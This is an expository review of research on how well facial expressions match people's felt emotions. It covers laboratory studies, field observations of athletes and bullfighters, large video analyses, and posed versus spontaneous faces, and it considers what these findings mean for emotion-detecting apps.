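| Emotion | Participants who made the expected movements | Average within-person correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57% smiled at single jokes, and 90% smiled or laughed at an unexpected funny event | .56 to .73 |
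| Other positive emotions | No figures | .04 to .36 |
| Surprise | At most 8% showed the full configuration, and usually a minority showed any part of it | .46 |
| Disgust | 11% to 37% showed at least part of the configuration | .04 to .35 |
| Sadness | No figures | .10 to .74 |
| Anger | 4% | .19 |
| Fear | None showed the full configuration, and 6% to 33% showed at least part of it | .06 to .11 |

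Amusement shows on the face much more consistently than other emotions. In one experiment, every participant gave a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks, when an experimenter clowned around. But people who find something funny usually smile without raising their cheeks. Single jokes produced a Duchenne smile in only 23% of listeners, so an app that required one before reporting amusement would miss most amused people. Pleasant pictures and imagined happy scenes moved the smiling muscle much less consistently than jokes did, so the high figures for amusement don't apply to a user who is quietly content.

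Disgust probably owes its first place in Durán and Fernández-Dols's ranking to their decision to treat amusement separately.

In one experiment on surprise, participants opened the door to leave the laboratory and found themselves in a strange new room. Each part of the expected surprised face, such as raised brows or wide eyes, appeared in only 21% to 33% of participants, depending on the part and the experimental condition. In another experiment, people played a computer game in which enemies suddenly appeared. Players who said this had surprised them raised their eyebrows 21% of the time.

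The strongest result for an unpleasant emotion is a within-person correlation of .74 for sadness. Participants continuously rated how sad a film made them, and observers rated the sadness in their faces. Reisenzein and colleagues advise caution because the film showed a crying woman, whom some viewers may have mimicked. The observers may also have noticed other cues, such as a lowered head. The other within-person correlations for sadness were .40 or lower, and several used ratings of how unpleasant a picture, sound or word was rather than how sad people felt.

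The evidence on anger and fear is limited. The 4% for anger in the table comes from second graders who lost a game and a prize to a child who cheated. The fear figures come mostly from people watching a frightening film and from people with a spider phobia approaching a spider. Among those with the phobia, 33% of the highly distressed people showed parts of the fear configuration, compared with 6% of the mildly distressed. Intensity may therefore matter for fear, but two thirds of even the highly distressed group showed no part of the configuration.

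More recently, *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* used automatic face analysis with 148 people and found a similar order, with between-person correlations of .43 for joy and .28 for anxiety.

### Weak feelings and hidden ones

When an emotion doesn't show, basic emotion theorists can argue that it may have been too weak to move the face or that the person may have hidden it. Reisenzein and colleagues tested both explanations against the evidence.

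Weak emotion surely explains some of the missing expressions, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason. If it were, facial electromyography (EMG), which uses electrodes to detect movements too small to see, should reveal a closer link between faces and reported feelings. Correlations based on EMG are typically lower than those based on visible movement. Moderate amusement is also enough to produce a close match between expression and reported feeling. When researchers tested directly whether the link gets closer as the feeling gets stronger, they found that it did for amusement, but not for surprise or sadness.

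Except for amusement, coherence between faces and reported feelings usually isn't high even when people are alone, which is evidence against the idea that they are hiding their emotions from others. Having company makes no difference to the surprise configuration, and it sometimes increases and sometimes reduces the expression of disgust and sadness. People smile and laugh more with a friend beside them, even when they don't find the material any funnier. This fits Fridlund's view of the smile as something people do for each other. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that amusement may show so clearly, even in people sitting alone, because most humor is social.

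People may conceal negative feelings in conversation. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers reported the most anger in the part of the experiment meant to make them angry. But software that analyzed their faces detected no more anger in that part than in the parts meant to cause joy or sadness, and it detected about as much joy in the anger part as in the joy part. The speakers may have hidden their anger out of politeness, or the software may have misread their faces.

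A third explanation is that the experiments were badly done. Reisenzein and colleagues don't think this accounts for most of the low figures, since researchers used the same methods to study amusement and found high coherence.

Reisenzein and colleagues suggest a modest repair to the theory: an emotion may move the face only if the person isn't suppressing it and some further condition, which they call "factor X", is met. So far, researchers have looked for this factor only in surprise. The evidence counts against several candidates, including that the event must be new, must matter to the person's goals, or must require a quick look around. The evidence against the last candidate is a problem for explanations like the one Russell gave for the wide eyes of fear, at least if we extend them to surprise. If there is a factor X, an app's developers would need to identify it, and the app would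 need to detect whether it was present when the user took the picture. If there isn't, the theory needs a larger change, but Reisenzein and colleagues found that none of its rivals explains all the results either.

### Single movements

The full configurations are rare, but their parts might still be informative. Namba and colleagues tested this with the secretly filmed students by examining which of the 16 emotion ratings predicted each action unit, and which action units predicted each rating.

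Ratings significantly predicted three movements. Each additional point of reported surprise multiplied the odds of a raised inner brow by 3.4, and each additional point of disgust multiplied the odds of a raised upper lip by 2.65. Tightened eyelids became more likely with both happiness and contempt, so they would be a poor guide to whether someone's feelings were pleasant. In the other direction, from movements to ratings, students whose lip corners went up rated their amusement about 2 points higher on the nine-point scale, and those who raised their upper lip rated their disgust about 4 points higher.

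A difference of 4 points is large. Because these students had no audience and did not know about the camera, the result is better evidence that some facial movements accompany feelings than a result from people who know that others will see their faces. But the analysis used only one frame per film from each of 29 students. The raised inner brow appeared in just 12 of the 116 frames, and the range of uncertainty for its link with surprise ran from 1.75 to 8.08. The researchers also used a stepwise procedure to select predictors, which tends to exaggerate the links that remain. The lip corners rose in only 21% of the frames, so most frames showed no smile.

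The lowered brow (AU4) is a common movement that can be hard to assign to one emotion. In the studies that Reisenzein and colleagues review, it appeared in sadness, anger and fear more often than any other movement predicted for those emotions. In some studies it was also the most frequent facial reaction to disgusting things, although it isn't one of the movements predicted for disgust. Some surprising events produced it as often as they produced the movements predicted for surprise. Reisenzein and colleagues think it may accompany something these states have in common, such as unpleasantness, a blocked goal or mental effort. That would support a theory like Scherer's over one in which each emotion has its own program for the face.

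### Averages of many faces

By far the largest experiment of this kind, reported by Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, seems at first to support a more optimistic view. People recruited online watched short videos in front of their webcams and chose from 34 emotion categories to describe how they felt. The videos showed births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes, pets and landscapes. The researchers recorded 45,231 reactions, largely from North America, Europe and Japan, to 2,185 videos. They found 21 dimensions of reported experience common to English-speaking and Japanese participants, and facial expressions predicted at least 12 of them.

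These predictions were accurate for groups. For each video, the researchers averaged the facial reactions of everyone who watched it and used them to predict the average feeling that people reported. They estimated that with enough viewers, the correlation between predicted and reported feelings would reach .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan. When they used a recording of one viewer instead of an average, the correlation fell to .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. Even these lower correlations measure how well one person's face predicted what *other* people felt about the video on average.

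Averages do better because they cancel out much of what is peculiar to each viewer. In the United States, a single recording captured 14.5% of the variation in expression that was relevant to predicting the average feeling. The researchers give a formula for how this share grows with the number of recordings, N:

share captured by N recordings = 1 / (1 + (1 − s) / (N × s)), where s is the share captured by one

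With s = .145, ten recordings capture about 63% and fifty capture about 89%. A film studio could therefore learn a good deal about a scene from the faces of fifty test viewers, since they all react to the same scene. A mood tracker would not get the same benefit from fifty selfies of one user, who may be in a different state each time.

Cowen and colleagues also tested how well people's faces predicted their own reported feelings. Of the variation in reported feelings that faces could explain, 70% was specific to the individual, so faces do carry some information about a person's own reaction to a video. This figure doesn't show how much of the total variation faces explained. The researchers say it is difficult to determine how accurate the predictions were for individuals, because they don't know how consistently people would rate the same feeling twice. They conclude that their results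 do not support versions of basic emotion theory in which "facial movements are diagnostic of underlying emotional states". The team included people from Hume AI, a company that develops software for measuring emotional expression, so not all of them had an interest in reaching this conclusion.

Two features of the design probably made the faces easier to interpret. In a pilot version, some participants said they had held back their reactions, so the researchers added an instruction to "use your face expressively" and to react in a way that others would understand. The recordings therefore show people communicating about something emotional while they watched it. The researchers also based their predictions on emotion labels given to the recordings by human raters and by a neural network trained on human ratings, rather than on a list of action units. So the experiment tests how well the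 emotions that observers see in a face predict the emotions that people report.

The 12 dimensions also group emotions differently from the usual six labels. Sadness and anger, which six-label apps treat as different, shared a single dimension because people expressed them in similar ways. Fear and anxiety shared another for the same reason.

### Positive feelings without a special smile

An app with six emotion labels has only one, "happy", for nearly every pleasant feeling. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, looked for differences among 22 positive emotions, from amusement and pride to relief and schadenfreude. They asked 163 Dutch speakers aged 18 to 34 to recall a time they had felt each emotion and tell the story to a camera while alone in a room. Participants could choose events that had affected them personally, whereas a standard film clip amuses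 some viewers and bores others. For 19 of the 22 emotions, participants reported feeling the emotion fairly strongly again while they told the story.

The results fell into three groups:

- Five emotions had no facial movement that was specially associated with them: admiration, awe, being moved, feeling respected, and *amae*, a Japanese term for the pleasure of depending on someone's indulgence.
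- Nine had associated movements that did not include a smile. Determination went with a raised chin, for example, and hope with raised eyebrows.
- Eight had associated movements that did include a smile, among them amusement, triumph and tenderness.

Nine of the emotions each had a unique pattern. Another eight fell into four pairs, and the two emotions in each pair shared a pattern. Gratitude looked like relief, for example, and tenderness looked like triumph.

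People smiled often in all 22 emotions, including gratitude. The analysis did not link smiling to gratitude because it tested whether a movement was more common in one emotion than across all 22. Smiles appeared in 89% of the amusement clips, which was 21% above the overall rate and implies an overall rate of about 74%. A smile in one of these clips therefore barely helps to distinguish amusement from the other 21 emotions. The head turn associated with interest is similarly uninformative, since it appeared in 96% of the interest clips but was only 6% more likely there than elsewhere. Manokara and colleagues classify the effects as small and expect that comparing positive with negative emotions would produce larger ones.

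Some of the finer distinctions may also be due to chance. The researchers tested 10 movements in 22 emotions, or 220 possible associations. At their 5% threshold, about 11 would pass even if no movement were related to any emotion. Because 46 passed, some of the associations are clearly real, but a pattern that differs from a similar one by a single movement could easily disappear in a second sample.

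Participants chose the clips after the recording session by watching their own videos and picking the 2 to 5 seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most intensely. They may have chosen moments that matched their idea of what pride or relief looks like. A mood tracker gets whatever moment the user photographs, which will usually be less expressive. The movements in a clip also didn't have to occur at the same time, so a "pattern" of raised brows and a raised chin may never have been visible in any one frame.

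The software also limited what the study could measure. It could detect 25 action units, but only 10 of them agreed well enough with a human coder's judgments to use. Those ten did not include the lowered brow or the lowered lip corners. The five emotions without a special movement might therefore have one that the study could not measure, or they might show in some other way, such as tears when someone feels moved.

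### Differences between people

An average correlation can hide the difference between people whose faces are easy to read and people whose faces show almost nothing. In one of the picture-viewing studies that Reisenzein and colleagues review, the average within-person correlation between pleasant feelings and activity of the smiling muscle was .36 for women and .04 for men. But sex doesn't make a consistent difference. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, the correlation between reported and facial joy was almost the same for men (.40) and women (.42).

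The link between faces and feelings may also be weaker in older adults. Sato and Saito (2024), in *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults*, found only three studies that compared this link in older and younger adults. In one, people watched films and rated from moment to moment how pleasant they felt, while electrodes measured activity in the muscle that lowers the brow. The muscle became more active as feelings became less pleasant, but the link was weaker in older adults. Another study found a weaker link between enjoyment of flavored gels and activity of a chewing muscle, though chewing isn't really an emotional expression. The third, which used sad films, found no age difference, possibly because participants rated how activated they felt instead of how pleasant they felt.

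Both studies that found a difference came from Sato and Saito's research group, and other researchers have yet to confirm the result. If it is confirmed, a frown will be a less accurate sign of displeasure in an older user than in a younger one. Sato and Saito speculate that the weaker link could be a way of coping with emotion, since older adults tend to report greater well-being, but no study has tested this.

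Babies cannot report their feelings, so researchers have to guess at them. In a 1983 experiment, babies scowled when someone took away a cookie they had just been given, and the researchers interpreted the scowls as anger. According to Barrett and colleagues, members of the same team later decided that such facial movements went with distress in general.

Cultural differences can also make a method that works well in one country fail in another. When Cowen and colleagues trained a statistical model on American reactions and applied it to Japanese ones, its predictions of average feelings were useless, with a correlation of .01. The Japanese participants had made many of the same movements less intensely, and the correlation rose to .67 after the researchers adjusted for intensity. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, but the failure is a warning against training an app in one country and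 selling it in another. In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues found no studies that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies.

### What an induced emotion leaves out

Laboratory experiments let researchers know what caused an emotion and when, which is hard to find out elsewhere, but they cover a narrow range of emotions. An experimenter can amuse people with a joke as well as anyone could in ordinary life, but can't ethically arrange a bereavement or a betrayal. This may be partly why so much of the evidence concerns amusement and so little concerns anger and fear, which are among the emotions a user might most want a mood tracker to detect.

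Most participants also watch events rather than take part in them, so they have nobody to threaten when a film shows an injustice and nobody to ask for help when a scene is sad. If Fridlund or Barrett is right about what facial expressions are for, people should scowl and look sad less often when watching a film than in a real quarrel or after a real loss. The low figures in this research would then partly reflect the situations experimenters chose, although people also showed little anger in the experiments where somebody provoked them face to face.

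Some mismatches between face and feeling will also arise because the report and the image cover different moments. A participant who rates their feelings after a three-minute clip is summarizing everything they felt, while the coder may be looking at a single frame from the middle. Studies in which people rate their feelings continuously avoid this problem, but monitoring an emotion while having it could change it.

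Experimenters also decide how often each emotion occurs. In a study with four films, a quarter of the recordings show people who have just watched something disgusting, and few show people in no particular mood. People taking selfies are much more likely to be in no particular mood. Even an accurate laboratory figure therefore needs adjusting for how common each emotion is before it applies to selfies.

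Reisenzein and colleagues proposed that researchers look outside the laboratory for situations in which most people do show the full facial configurations. If they found any, they could test the elements of those situations separately in experiments to learn what caused the expressions.

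## Field observations of people in emotional situations

Someone who wins a national title or faces a charging bull probably feels something stronger than a student watching a film clip, and often has a real audience. If people in laboratories rarely make the full facial configurations because their emotions are too weak or because they have no audience, those configurations should appear more often in real contests and dangers. Psychologists have therefore looked for them in bowling alleys, stadiums and bullrings. They can usually establish what happened and how a face moved, but finding out what the person felt is much harder.

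### Smiles and audiences

In *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, Kraut and Johnston (1979) observed bowlers, who watch the pins fall with their backs to their friends and turn around a moment later. If happiness were enough to produce a smile, bowlers would smile at the pins. Over 1,793 balls, they often smiled when looking at and talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study, of 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins but often smiled when facing their friends.

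Kraut and Johnston found a similar pattern among 663 pedestrians, who were much more likely to smile if they were talking, but only slightly more likely to smile in nice weather than in unpleasant. Hockey fans smiled when they were socially involved, but also after events that favored their team.

*Are smiles a sign of happiness?* (Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, 2015) reports the figures from these observations and from a 2003 study of bowlers and soccer fans. The table also includes results from the paper's own two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match.

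| People observed | Smiled while interacting | Smiled while not interacting |
|---|---|---|
| Bowlers (1979) | 42% | 4% |
| Ice hockey fans (1979) | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians (1979) | 62% | 12% |
| Bowlers after a strike (2003) | 78% | 9% |
| Soccer fans after a goal (2003) | 70% | 7% |
| Spanish judo winners | 28% | 17% |
| International judo winners | 47% | 10% |

Pedestrians who are chatting may be happier than those walking alone, so their smiles could still reflect how they feel. This explanation works less well for bowlers, who have scored the same strike whichever way they are facing. But a smile may take a second or two to form, and by then the bowler may have turned around.

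A 1995 study of Olympic gold medalists avoids this problem of timing. The medalists smiled up to 76% of the time while receiving their medals or greeting spectators. They smiled only 10% of the time while waiting behind the podium and 3% while listening to the national anthem, although these two periods lasted about 20 seconds each on average. Those who later described their feelings to the researchers remembered being similarly happy throughout. Basic emotion theorists could plausibly attribute the lack of smiling during the anthem to a display rule that requires people to look solemn, but that rule doesn't explain why the medalists smiled so little while waiting.

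Audiences affect other facial expressions as well. Fridlund (1991) lists experiments in which the presence of other people changed the faces participants made while tasting and smelling things, and says eye contact is especially important. The effect may also depend on culture. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Chinese eight-year-olds smiled more intensely when they played a computer game in a team than when they played alone, while Dutch children did not.

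### Judo winners in photographs and on video

Judo matches can end in an instant, so researchers know exactly when an athlete learns they have won. Matsumoto and Willingham (2006) studied judo medal matches at the 2004 Athens Olympics, and their results favored basic emotion theory. Of 40 athletes who had just won a gold- or bronze-medal match, 29 (73%) showed a Duchenne smile. Matsumoto and Willingham argued that the audience probably did not influence these smiles, because they analyzed each athlete's first expression after the match.

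Crivelli and colleagues used video and got a very different result. They filmed the 2010 Spanish under-23 championship and coded every facial movement that 55 winners made in the seven seconds after their matches. Only 8 (15%) made a Duchenne smile. In a second study, they coded the first five seconds after 119 instant wins from two commercial DVDs of international judo, and found Duchenne smiles in 25 winners (21%). The most common reactions in both studies were a dropped jaw and a lowered head, perhaps just because the winners were out of breath and straightening their uniforms.

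Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each team selected the moments it analyzed. Matsumoto and Willingham used 190 of the 2,735 pictures a professional sports photographer had taken, and such a photographer is likely to take a picture when a face looks striking. Crivelli and colleagues coded a fixed period for every winner, whatever the face did. They add that a still photograph makes it harder to tell whether a smile is a Duchenne smile, and that Matsumoto and Willingham didn't separate athletes who were interacting with the audience from those who weren't. But coding a fixed period misses any smile that starts after it ends. The Duchenne smiles that Crivelli and colleagues observed began an average of about 2.5 seconds after the match.

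The contests also differed. More than half of the winners in the video studies had won only a preliminary match. Among those who had won a gold- or bronze-medal match, 24 of 78 (31%) made a Duchenne smile. These winners are a fairer comparison with the Olympic medalists, but their rate is still less than half the rate in the photographs. An Olympic medal may be more exciting than the titles in the video studies, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

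Crivelli and colleagues argue that interaction with the audience explains these smiles better than happiness does, as Fridlund's theory predicts. They counted winners as interacting if they faced the audience and made a communicative gesture, such as a greeting or a sign of triumph. Of the 33 Duchenne smiles in the two studies, 31 came from winners who were interacting. In the international study, interacting multiplied the odds of a Duchenne smile by 5.95. Winning a medal match rather than a preliminary one multiplied the odds by 2.58, but this effect was not statistically significant.

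This comparison has three weaknesses. Nobody asked the international fighters how they felt, so the analysis uses winning a medal as a measure of happiness, although people who win preliminary matches are presumably happy too. The ranges of uncertainty also overlap (1.29 to 27.56 for interaction and 0.97 to 6.84 for medals). Finally, winners who gesture in triumph may be the happiest ones, so happiness could cause both the gesture and the smile.

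In the Spanish study, 20 medalists rated their feelings between 2 and 30 minutes after the match. Those who had made a Duchenne smile rated their happiness 6.33 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.29 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference. The estimated effect, equivalent to a correlation of .39, is within the range found in laboratory studies of humor that compared people with each other. The ratings do support the narrower conclusion that winners can feel very happy without making a Duchenne smile in the first seconds after a victory.

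Because Crivelli and colleagues studied only winners, their results also can't show how much more often winners smile than losers do. The losers in Athens at first looked sad or showed no expression, according to the radio station KALW (2016). If losers hardly ever smile, a smile right after a match is good evidence that the person won, even if most winners don't smile.

The athletes in Athens first reacted in similar ways, but within a few seconds their expressions began to differ by culture. According to Gallant and colleagues, athletes from individualistic cultures expressed their emotions more, while those from collectivist cultures masked them more. Two photographs of the same athlete, taken a few seconds apart, could therefore suggest different feelings.

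### Faces in the bullring

Bullfighters are a better test for fear because they are in danger while being filmed. Psychologists filmed 22 advanced students of a Spanish bullfighting school as they fought, and interviewed 15 of them about what they had felt. Twelve reported happiness while they were leading the bull past with the cape, and seven reported fear just before they charged to kill it. According to basic emotion theory, happiness should have pulled up their lip corners and fear should have raised their upper eyelids, but the coders found neither movement.

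The bullfighters pushed their lips forward into a funnel in 88% of the observations of cape work and 89% of those of the final charge. All but one of the men interviewed said they had been unaware of their expressions, and none had learned or been told to make them. This counts against the idea that they were following a display rule, at least consciously.

The researchers then showed short clips of the fights to 149 people in the United States, with everything but the face blacked out. Viewers who found an expression familiar associated it with anything from joking to crying or being about to vomit. When they named emotions, they most often chose negative ones such as anger, sadness and pain. Viewers also have trouble reading athletes' faces. *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?* (Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues, 2015) concludes that viewers fail to use information that the facial movements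 contain.

As in many laboratory studies, the reports covered more time than the images. The reports covered a whole stage of the fight, while the images covered stretches of one to four seconds. The camera also had to follow the men as they moved, so it could have missed some expressions. Some of their facial movements may also have come from physical effort, since open mouths and wide nostrils help people breathe during hard exercise, and people often frown when they expect to make an effort. Looking for stronger emotions in the field can therefore introduce physical strain, which makes faces harder to interpret.

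### Expressions and contexts in six million videos

Judo matches and bullfights are a small and unusual part of human life. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used machine learning to cover much more of it, including weddings, concerts and practical jokes. Working with researchers at Google, they analyzed six million public videos from 144 countries. The method had four main steps, according to Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, and a report in Scientific American, *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*:

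1. English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long, and chose labels such as "awe" or "triumph" for a highlighted face.
2. A neural network learned from these ratings to label faces by itself. The researchers kept the 16 labels on which it performed best.
3. Other networks identified the context of each video, such as a wedding or a fireworks display.
4. The researchers calculated how strongly each facial label was associated with each context, and compared these associations across 12 regions of the world.

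The associations would have been partly circular if the context networks had used people's faces to identify the context. The researchers therefore identified the contexts in half of the videos from text alone, such as titles and descriptions, and found similar but slightly weaker associations.

Faces labeled "awe" occurred more often in videos with fireworks, "amusement" in videos with practical jokes, and "triumph" in videos of sporting events. Each of the 16 expressions was associated with distinct contexts around the world, and the regions shared about 70% of the associations.

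The 70% measures how similar the regions are, not how often people make a particular face in a particular context. Suppose people in every region looked awed in 3% of fireworks videos and 1% of other videos. The regions would match perfectly, even though people rarely looked awed in fireworks videos.

An association between an expression and a context also doesn't show what people felt, because nobody asked the people in the videos. A wedding guest who envies the couple may smile as broadly as one who is delighted for them, and both smiles would strengthen the association between smiling and weddings. Guests may also smile because others expect it or because someone is pointing a phone at them. Cowen and Prasad explain that the team used mobile phone videos for one of its analyses because these were more likely to show natural expressions. But people may still perform for the person filming,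 and people choose which videos to upload.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American that the raters' beliefs could have influenced the results. The raters all came from the same culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl". A network trained on their answers learns what these raters thought a face expressed. The raters also saw each face in a video clip, so the surroundings may have influenced their labels.

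Cowen told the magazine that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements" and that the team did not claim to infer it. He said that the same expression at sporting events might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another. His co-author Dacher Keltner went further in an article by Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley, saying that the results support Darwin's theory that "expressing emotion in our faces is universal among humans". The two statements are compatible only if "expressing emotion" means making a face that others associate with an emotion, whether or not the person feels it.

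Cowen and colleagues later collected self-reports in their webcam experiment, but those participants were watching videos rather than attending the weddings and funerals themselves.

### Small-scale societies

Even videos from 144 countries leave out many people who rarely appear online, including those in small, remote societies. Barrett and colleagues found no measurements of spontaneous faces from such societies. The best-known research in one, by Ekman and Friesen in New Guinea, used posed faces. They asked people to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. The poses show what people think grief looks like, which may be quite different from how a grieving parent's face looks.

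Later research doesn't seem to have filled the gap. Gallant and colleagues searched three databases in May 2024 and found 21 studies of how people from different cultures produce facial expressions. The participants included Japanese infants, Hmong American students, Gabonese students and Olympic athletes, but none of the studies recorded spontaneous expressions in a small-scale society. The search could have missed fieldwork that anthropologists described in other terms.

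Gallant and colleagues nevertheless conclude that spontaneous expressions are largely universal. Their evidence from outside the laboratory is narrow. They classify only four of the studies as naturalistic, and one of these is the study of children playing a computer game. The other three observed athletes who had just won or lost, and two of these studies report the same number of athletes from the same list of countries. Even if winners everywhere react alike, their expressions may not reveal their feelings. For example, judo winners from many countries drop their jaws, perhaps because they are short of breath.

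### Realism and knowledge of feelings

Field studies show what faces do, and how often, when people aren't following a researcher's instructions. For example, most of the pedestrians who were interacting smiled, although nothing special had happened to them. Software that treated every smile as a sign of happiness would therefore label most people in a friendly chat as happy, and the observers on the street couldn't tell how often that would be right.

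Researchers in the field usually have to guess what people feel from the situation, assuming that winners are happy and that people facing a bull are afraid. But a judo winner might feel relief or exhaustion before any happiness, and researchers can usually ask what someone felt only afterward.

A phone can prompt its owner to report how they feel seconds after taking a picture, which was not possible with bullfighters. But people taking selfies have seldom just won a title or escaped a bull, and they always know they are being photographed.

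## Posed expressions and single frames compared with spontaneous movement

Psychologists have relied on posed still photographs for decades, but these differ in several ways from what faces do during an emotion. A selfie may be closer to a model's pose than to a spontaneous reaction, such as a bowler's after a strike, and it captures only one frame of a moving face.

### How researchers made the standard photographs

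According to Dawel and colleagues, two thirds of the psychology and neuroscience studies from 2000 to 2020 on how people perceive faces took their pictures from four sources: the photographs of Ekman and his colleagues, the Radboud Faces Database, the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces and NimStim.

For most of the Ekman pictures and for the Radboud set, models followed instructions about individual parts of the face. The instructions for disgust start with "Wrinkle your nose, let your lips part" and never mention disgust. For the Karolinska and NimStim sets, the researchers named an emotion and the models acted it. *Warsaw set of emotional facial expression pictures* describes a third method. The researchers selected 60 young Poles, looking for people with acting experience, and developed exercises based on the Stanislavski method, in which actors draw on their memories of emotions. These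 models also posed on request, though they may have felt some of what they showed.

The happy faces in Ekman and Friesen's *Pictures of Facial Affect* are an exception, because the photographer caught the models smiling spontaneously during the session. Other researchers found that the happy faces were symmetrical and the negative ones lopsided, and attributed this to the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Ekman pointed out that the happy faces were spontaneous and the negative ones posed, which could also explain the result.

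Dawel and colleagues had 16 people rate how genuine each standard photograph looked, from −7 (completely fake) to +7 (completely genuine). They also collected ratings of how natural each picture looked, telling raters that a polite smile counts as natural. The table gives the share of pictures with an average rating below zero, averaged across the four databases they tested.

| Emotion | Looked fake | Looked unnatural |
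|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Sadness | 40.3% | 28.1% |
| Surprise | 44.5% | 14.4% |
| Fear | 59.8% | 35.4% |
| Anger | 67.7% | 41.5% |
| Disgust | 72.1% | 46.7% |

These ratings measure impressions, and a pose can give a false impression. The models posed the sad faces in *Pictures of Facial Affect*, yet none of those faces had an average rating below zero. In experiments that compare happy faces with negative ones, people may also be reacting to how genuine the expressions look rather than how pleasant they are, because happiness is the only clearly pleasant emotion in the standard six and the only one that was nearly always rated as genuine in these photographs.

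### Two routes to the same muscles

Posed and spontaneous expressions use separate nerve pathways. Straulino and colleagues explain that the signals for a smile on request come from the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, while those for a smile at a joke start in deeper areas of the brain and travel by other pathways to the same facial nerve. Damage to one pathway can spare the other, leaving some patients able to smile only on request (emotional paresis) and others only spontaneously (volitional paresis).

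The voluntary route mainly controls the mouth area, while the deeper areas have more influence around the eyes. This fits the old idea that people can spot a fake smile by looking at the eyes, but the division isn't strict. Straulino and colleagues found that the eyebrows moved slightly farther apart in posed smiles than in spontaneous ones. They take this as a hint that voluntary control extends to the upper face, which would help explain why people can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose.

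Posed and spontaneous expressions can use the same muscles, so a photograph of a raised lip corner doesn't show which kind it is. The timing may give a clue. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (Cong, Yurdum et al., 2025) describes research in which posed expressions more often started on the right side of the face and spontaneous ones on the left. But a viewer would need a recording to see which side moved first.

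### What people do when asked to pose

If posed faces accurately copied spontaneous ones, they would match the proposed configurations about as often. For *Toward a Dialect Theory* (2007), Elfenbein, Beaupré and colleagues asked 30 students in Quebec and 30 in Gabon to pose ten emotions so that their friends would easily understand what they felt. The students received each emotion word with a dictionary definition, could practice in front of a mirror, and pressed a button when they were satisfied.

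For surprise, 50% of the Quebec students and 60% of the Gabonese students posed the full configuration. By contrast, at most 8% of the people who were actually surprised in laboratory experiments showed it. The advantage of posing was smaller or absent for some other emotions:

- For happiness, 53% of the Quebec students and 27% of the Gabonese students posed a Duchenne smile.
- For disgust, the figures for the full configuration were 30% and 27%.
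- For sadness, they were only 17% and 3%. Across the six basic categories, people in laboratory studies made the full spontaneous configuration about 13% of the time.

Cordaro, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural variations in 22 emotional expressions across five cultures*, coded more than 2,600 posed displays from China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. The experimenters read out short scenarios that named the emotion, such as being insulted and feeling very angry about it. Barrett and colleagues compared both posing studies with the pooled results for spontaneous faces and concluded that the poses matched the proposed configurations more closely. They found the clearest common poses for anger, fear and surprise, and the weakest for disgust and sadness.

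The size of the difference depends partly on how researchers score the poses. Barrett and colleagues counted only lowered brows and raised upper lids in the Gabonese students' anger poses, leaving out the tight lips. When posing fear, 43% of the students in each group raised their brows, widened their eyes and opened their mouths. Elfenbein and colleagues call this face the prototype of surprise, but it is so close to one of the proposed fear configurations that another researcher could count it as a match for fear.

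Barrett and colleagues suggest that people who pose an emotion make the face they believe they make when they feel it, and that such beliefs often reflect stereotypes. The instructions encourage this, since a stereotype is a sensible choice for someone who wants to be understood. Elfenbein and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants used imagery to try to bring about the feeling before posing. Those poses varied more, and few movements were common to a majority of participants.

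Some poses are hard to recognize, even when viewers choose from a short list of emotions. Ekman asked New Guinea villagers to pose emotions, and Gallant and colleagues report that Americans recognized the poses "with high accuracy". According to Barrett and colleagues, 34 American students watched videotapes of nine villagers and chose among six words. The students picked the intended emotion for 73% of the happy poses and 68% of the sad ones, but for only 27% of the surprised and 18% of the fearful ones. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

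### The same people posing and remembering

Comparisons between separate studies can mislead, because the people, cameras and scoring all differ. Cong and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the same 40 Dutch and 39 Chinese people twice. First the participants described aloud a time when they had felt each of eight emotions: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, pride, compassion and love. Then they posed each emotion without speaking. Afterward they chose the part of each recording, up to five seconds long, that best represented their expression.

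Other people from the same country watched the clips without sound and picked one of the eight emotions. Dutch viewers chose the intended emotion for 32% of the posed clips and 19% of the spontaneous ones. Chinese viewers did so for 40% and 19%. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Dutch viewers recognized posed anger 37% of the time but spontaneous anger only 17% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Joy was the easiest spontaneous emotion to recognize, at 32%, compared with 57% for posed joy.

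Viewers recognized negative emotions better than positive ones in the posed clips, but positive emotions better in the spontaneous clips. A researcher who used only posed clips could therefore conclude that people are especially good at recognizing anger and fear, when this may be true only of acted anger and fear.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the spontaneous expressions, because the participants were talking as they remembered, and their mouths were forming words that viewers couldn't hear. Their feelings may also have been fairly mild. The Dutch participants rated the intensity of the remembered emotion at 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.0 for the original event. But people also talk and have mild feelings in ordinary life.

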